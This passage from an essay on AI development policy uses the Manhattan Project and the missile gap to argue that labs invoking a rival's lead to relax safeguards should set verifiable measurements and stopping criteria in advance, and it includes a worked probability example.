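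The clauses also differ in how easily outsiders can check them. A public release without safeguards leaves evidence, and OpenAI has promised to say when it relies on such a release. A lead is harder to check because it depends partly on models that rivals haven't released. Even for published models, estimates of the gap can differ by months, as they did for open-weight systems. A company under pressure could choose whichever estimate let it continue, so the policy should specify in advance which measurement counts and who will make it.

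### Deciding beforehand what would stop the work

Before speeding up, a holder should check that the other party exists, that it is still working on the hazard, and that finishing second would leave people worse off. Somebody who gains nothing from the answer should do the checking. Compton's warning may have been sincere, but it was also an argument for putting more effort into his own project. During the missile gap, the Air Force's estimates were among the highest, and the Army and Navy officers who doubted them had little influence.

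If checking takes time, she can meanwhile do work that would be useful with or without a rival. Developing better safety tests, for example, doesn't bring the hazard closer, and having the tests ready makes it less tempting to skip them later.

She should also write down which finding would end the project. Groves's standard was almost impossible to meet, because there is nearly always some report that nobody can explain away. Suppose he had started with a 50% chance that Germany had a large bomb project, and that a thorough investigation had an 80% chance of finding one if it existed. An investigation that found nothing would have lowered the probability to 17%, and a second, independent one would have lowered it to about 4%, but no number of them could have lowered it to zero.

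At 4%, continuing would still have been right if being unprepared for a German bomb was more than 25 times as bad as continuing for no reason, and many people in 1944 would have thought it was. But somebody would have had to make that argument openly and state the probability below which it no longer held.

The people doing the work also need to hear the result. If only the director can see the evidence and apply the rule, scientists like Rotblat's colleagues have no chance to reconsider. Setting a date for the next review helps too, because a programme that grows every month becomes harder to stop.

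Finally, the rule should state the purpose of the work. The Manhattan Project began as a defence against Germany and ended with the bombing of Japan, and no single decision marked the change. If the original reason disappears and somebody proposes another, the holder should judge the new one as if the project had not yet begun.
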